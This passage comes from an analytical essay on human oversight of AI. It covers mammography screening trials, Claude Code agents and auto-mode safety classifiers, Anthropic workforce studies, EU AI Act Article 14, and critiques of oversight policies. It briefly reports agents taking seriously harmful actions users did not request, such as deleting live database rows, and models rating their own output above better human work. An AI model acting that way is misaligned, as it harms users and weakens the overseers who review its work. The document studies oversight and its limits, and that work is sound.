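| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, with plausible values from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but it did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

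AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Earlier detection is often valuable, but the count of cancers found overstates the benefit.

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen without one. ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. This procedure found 269 cancers. The researchers then counted how many of these each smaller set of readers had flagged:

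- the two radiologists: 250
- the AI system and one radiologist: 261
- the AI system alone: 246

The AI system alone read mammograms almost as well as two radiologists. But it missed 23 cancers that a radiologist had flagged, while the two radiologists missed 19 that it had flagged. The system worked alone only in the initial reading, and people still reviewed whatever it flagged. If a clinic adopted this arrangement, no radiologist would see the mammograms that the system cleared.

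Adding one radiologist to the system found 15 more cancers but required 55,581 readings, or about 3,700 for each extra cancer. If a reading takes 40 seconds, that is 41 hours of a radiologist's time per extra cancer. A health service with plenty of radiologists might consider this worthwhile, but one whose patients wait months for other scans might find more cancers by having its radiologists read those scans instead.

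### Software agents

Chess players and radiologists lost part of their work to systems that did it well. Programmers have also given up some of their work, but they have gained the job of managing the agents that do it.

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Its longest turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, have also grown. According to Anthropic, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most turns still returned to a person within a minute. The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were changing as well as the models' abilities.

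Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The rise in success suggests that people were not intervening less out of carelessness, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

#### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

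Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. The study counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a program must enforce and spot the month-end case it mishandles. A session counted as a success only if there was some evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. People rated as novices succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions, and those rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software professionals.

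These figures may exaggerate the value of expertise. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could have made its user look more expert. But the researchers compared sessions of the same kind and similar estimated value, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole gap.

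#### From approving actions to handling exceptions

With auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic made the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, people mainly handle exceptions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is consistent with the company's experiment with planted commands, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

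#### Managing the agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

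Employees could not have read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the hours needed to read one week's output at 250 words a minute: 12 for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance and accounting staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers. The output for engineers and researchers is about 6.4 million words, and someone reading for 40 hours a week would finish less than a tenth of it in that week.

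Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and its share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 per cent. These are shares of sessions, so they do not show how many hours people spent managing agents.

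One engineer complained that agents request help with trivial problems as urgently as with emergencies. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor model of what the person is doing and when it is worth interrupting her. He also notes that the study doesn't examine whether idle agents are a problem. An agent that waits an hour for a careful answer may cost the company very little, but pressure to keep every agent busy would encourage the hurried approvals that make review ineffective.

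Anthropic is an unusual employer and sells the agents it studied, so other companies may not follow the same course. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, published in July 2026, found that the shift towards specifying and checking work was visible in experiments but barely so in labour-market data. At Anthropic the shift has reached recruitment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that managers there now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones. If other companies also reduce the junior share of their hires, they could run short of the people whose judgement they are now seeking.

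### One path or several

In software, the person's role comes closest to a simple progression from checking every action to handling exceptions to setting goals. But all three roles coexist in Claude Code, where the same user may set a goal, answer an agent's question and inspect a risky change line by line in one day.

The rules of chess define winning, so once programs chose better moves than people, they did not need a person to set the goal. In breast screening, radiologists went from two readings per woman to little more than one, and they might next stop reading low-risk cases. But people would still have to choose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, which depends on values as well as accuracy.

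Fields also differ in how quickly people learn whether an answer was right. A chess game ends within hours, and a programmer can run tests in minutes. Anthropic suggests that such quick testing makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The MASAI researchers had to wait about two years after the screenings to count the interval cancers.

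In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. A task can also become verifiable, as mathematical proof did when computers became able to check it.

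Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models open-ended tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

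In research, the models were weak at the parts of the job that software users have mostly kept for themselves. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a company that replaced its reviewers with the same models might never notice that quality had fallen. The study covers one organisation's tasks and standards, and newer models may do better. For now, it supports keeping a person to judge open-ended work, even when the same model needs no help with a well-defined programming task.

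### Reasons to keep a person who adds no accuracy

Suppose a bank's system assesses loan applications more accurately than any employee, and employees who overrule it usually make the result worse. The bank might still have good reasons to involve a person.

One reason to keep a person involved is that an applicant should be able to contest a refusal. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. An appeal can also add information the system lacks. If the system is confident that an old debt is unpaid, it won't refer the case to a person, but the applicant knows she paid the debt and may have the receipt. Appeals can therefore expose confident errors that would be missed by a rule that refers only uncertain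 cases. However, they work only for people who learn that something went wrong, and a woman whose mammogram was wrongly cleared by software has no reason to appeal.

Somebody must also answer for the decision, and that person needs the authority to explain the bank's policy, compensate the applicant and change the system. A clerk who clicks "approve" 500 times a day lacks that authority. Accountability does not require an employee to approve each loan, because the law can hold the bank or its directors responsible for the system they chose.

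Legitimacy is a separate consideration. A defendant might reasonably object to being sentenced to prison by a machine, even one that predicted reoffending better than any judge. She may think that only a person who can understand what prison means, and whom the public can hold to account, should have that power over her. Others would prefer the more accurate system, especially if the judges were prejudiced. But if the judge always signs what the machine recommends, the defendant only appears to be sentenced by a person.

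A system that performs well on average may still fail disastrously in rare cases. If it handles *n* independent cases without a certain kind of failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of that failure is below about 3/*n*. Even a trial with as many women as the AI-supported group in MASAI could rule out only failures more common than about one in 17,700. A failure that affected one woman in 50,000 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of never occurring in such a trial.

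This is a reason to have a backup, but the backup need not always be a person. People are poor at watching for events that almost never happen, and in the heart-sound trial few doctors noticed that a system had started to fail. A person helps more when the dangerous action is easy to recognise in advance and there is time to stop it. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, people could review every irreversible action and leave the rest to automatic checks.

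### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article also requires them to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

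None of this yet applies to high-risk systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) also gives December 2027 as the deadline for most companies.

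#### Two people for one face

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the main uses of the technology, so the exception could cover much of what the rule was meant to control.

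Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 10 per cent of false matches and wrongly reject 10 per cent of true ones, and their errors are independent. If both must accept a match, they will let through only 1 per cent of false matches but reject 19 per cent of true ones. This rule protects innocent people but misses more wanted people, which is defensible when a false match can lead to an arrest.

In practice the protection would be weaker. Both checkers may see the same blurred image, and two strangers who look alike to one person will often look alike to another. A second checker who knows that the first said yes may also be less inclined to disagree. The article addresses this problem by requiring the checks to be made "separately", but a police force would still have to hide the first answer from the second checker.

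### Whether the overseer can do what the law expects

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against such policies. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies can therefore make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it.

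In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that general-purpose models make the overseer's job even harder. A face-matching system does one narrow task, so its developers can measure its error rate and a police force can specify where the officer's responsibility begins. There is no comparable standard of correctness for a language model's summary of a witness statement. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but the summary may still mislead by leaving out the detail that clears a suspect. An officer can detect the omission only by reading the whole statement, which uses up most of the time the summary was meant to save.

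Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is adequate evidence of safety, and prefer simpler technology where it is sufficient. This would avoid some errors, but officers who summarise statements by hand also leave things out. Comparing the two error rates would show whether a pause made people safer.

#### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

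In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers inadequately and had a poor safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

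Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had the authority to brake and should have been watching the road. But Uber had given her the dull task of watching a car that usually drove itself. People are known to fail at such tasks, so Uber could have foreseen that some drivers would stop paying attention.

Overseers may also suffer for doing the job properly. McClune argues that AI systems penalise the person whom the Act requires to be able to override them, and that nobody specifies who this person is or how they should do the job. She says the overseer is often a former senior employee, now a contractor, supervising the software that replaced them. She also cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

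#### The reply

Defenders of Article 14 can answer that it requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, rather than assuming people already have the abilities it lists. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose and support suitable overseers. If no competent person could detect the system's errors in the time available, the fault would lie with the provider or the organisation, not the overseer. On this reading, the law gives an overseer grounds to demand more time, better information or a working stop button.

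Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every action. Apart from the two-person rule, it would allow a person to monitor a system and step in, provided they could do so effectively. Anthropic warns that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with planted commands supports the point.

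This reply is weak because the article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. An organisation could train its staff and give them written authority to intervene without ever finding out whether they notice errors. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. A police force using face matching could mix known false matches in with the real ones and count how many get past both checkers. If most do, it would have to improve the checks or stop using the system, even if two people had signed each form.
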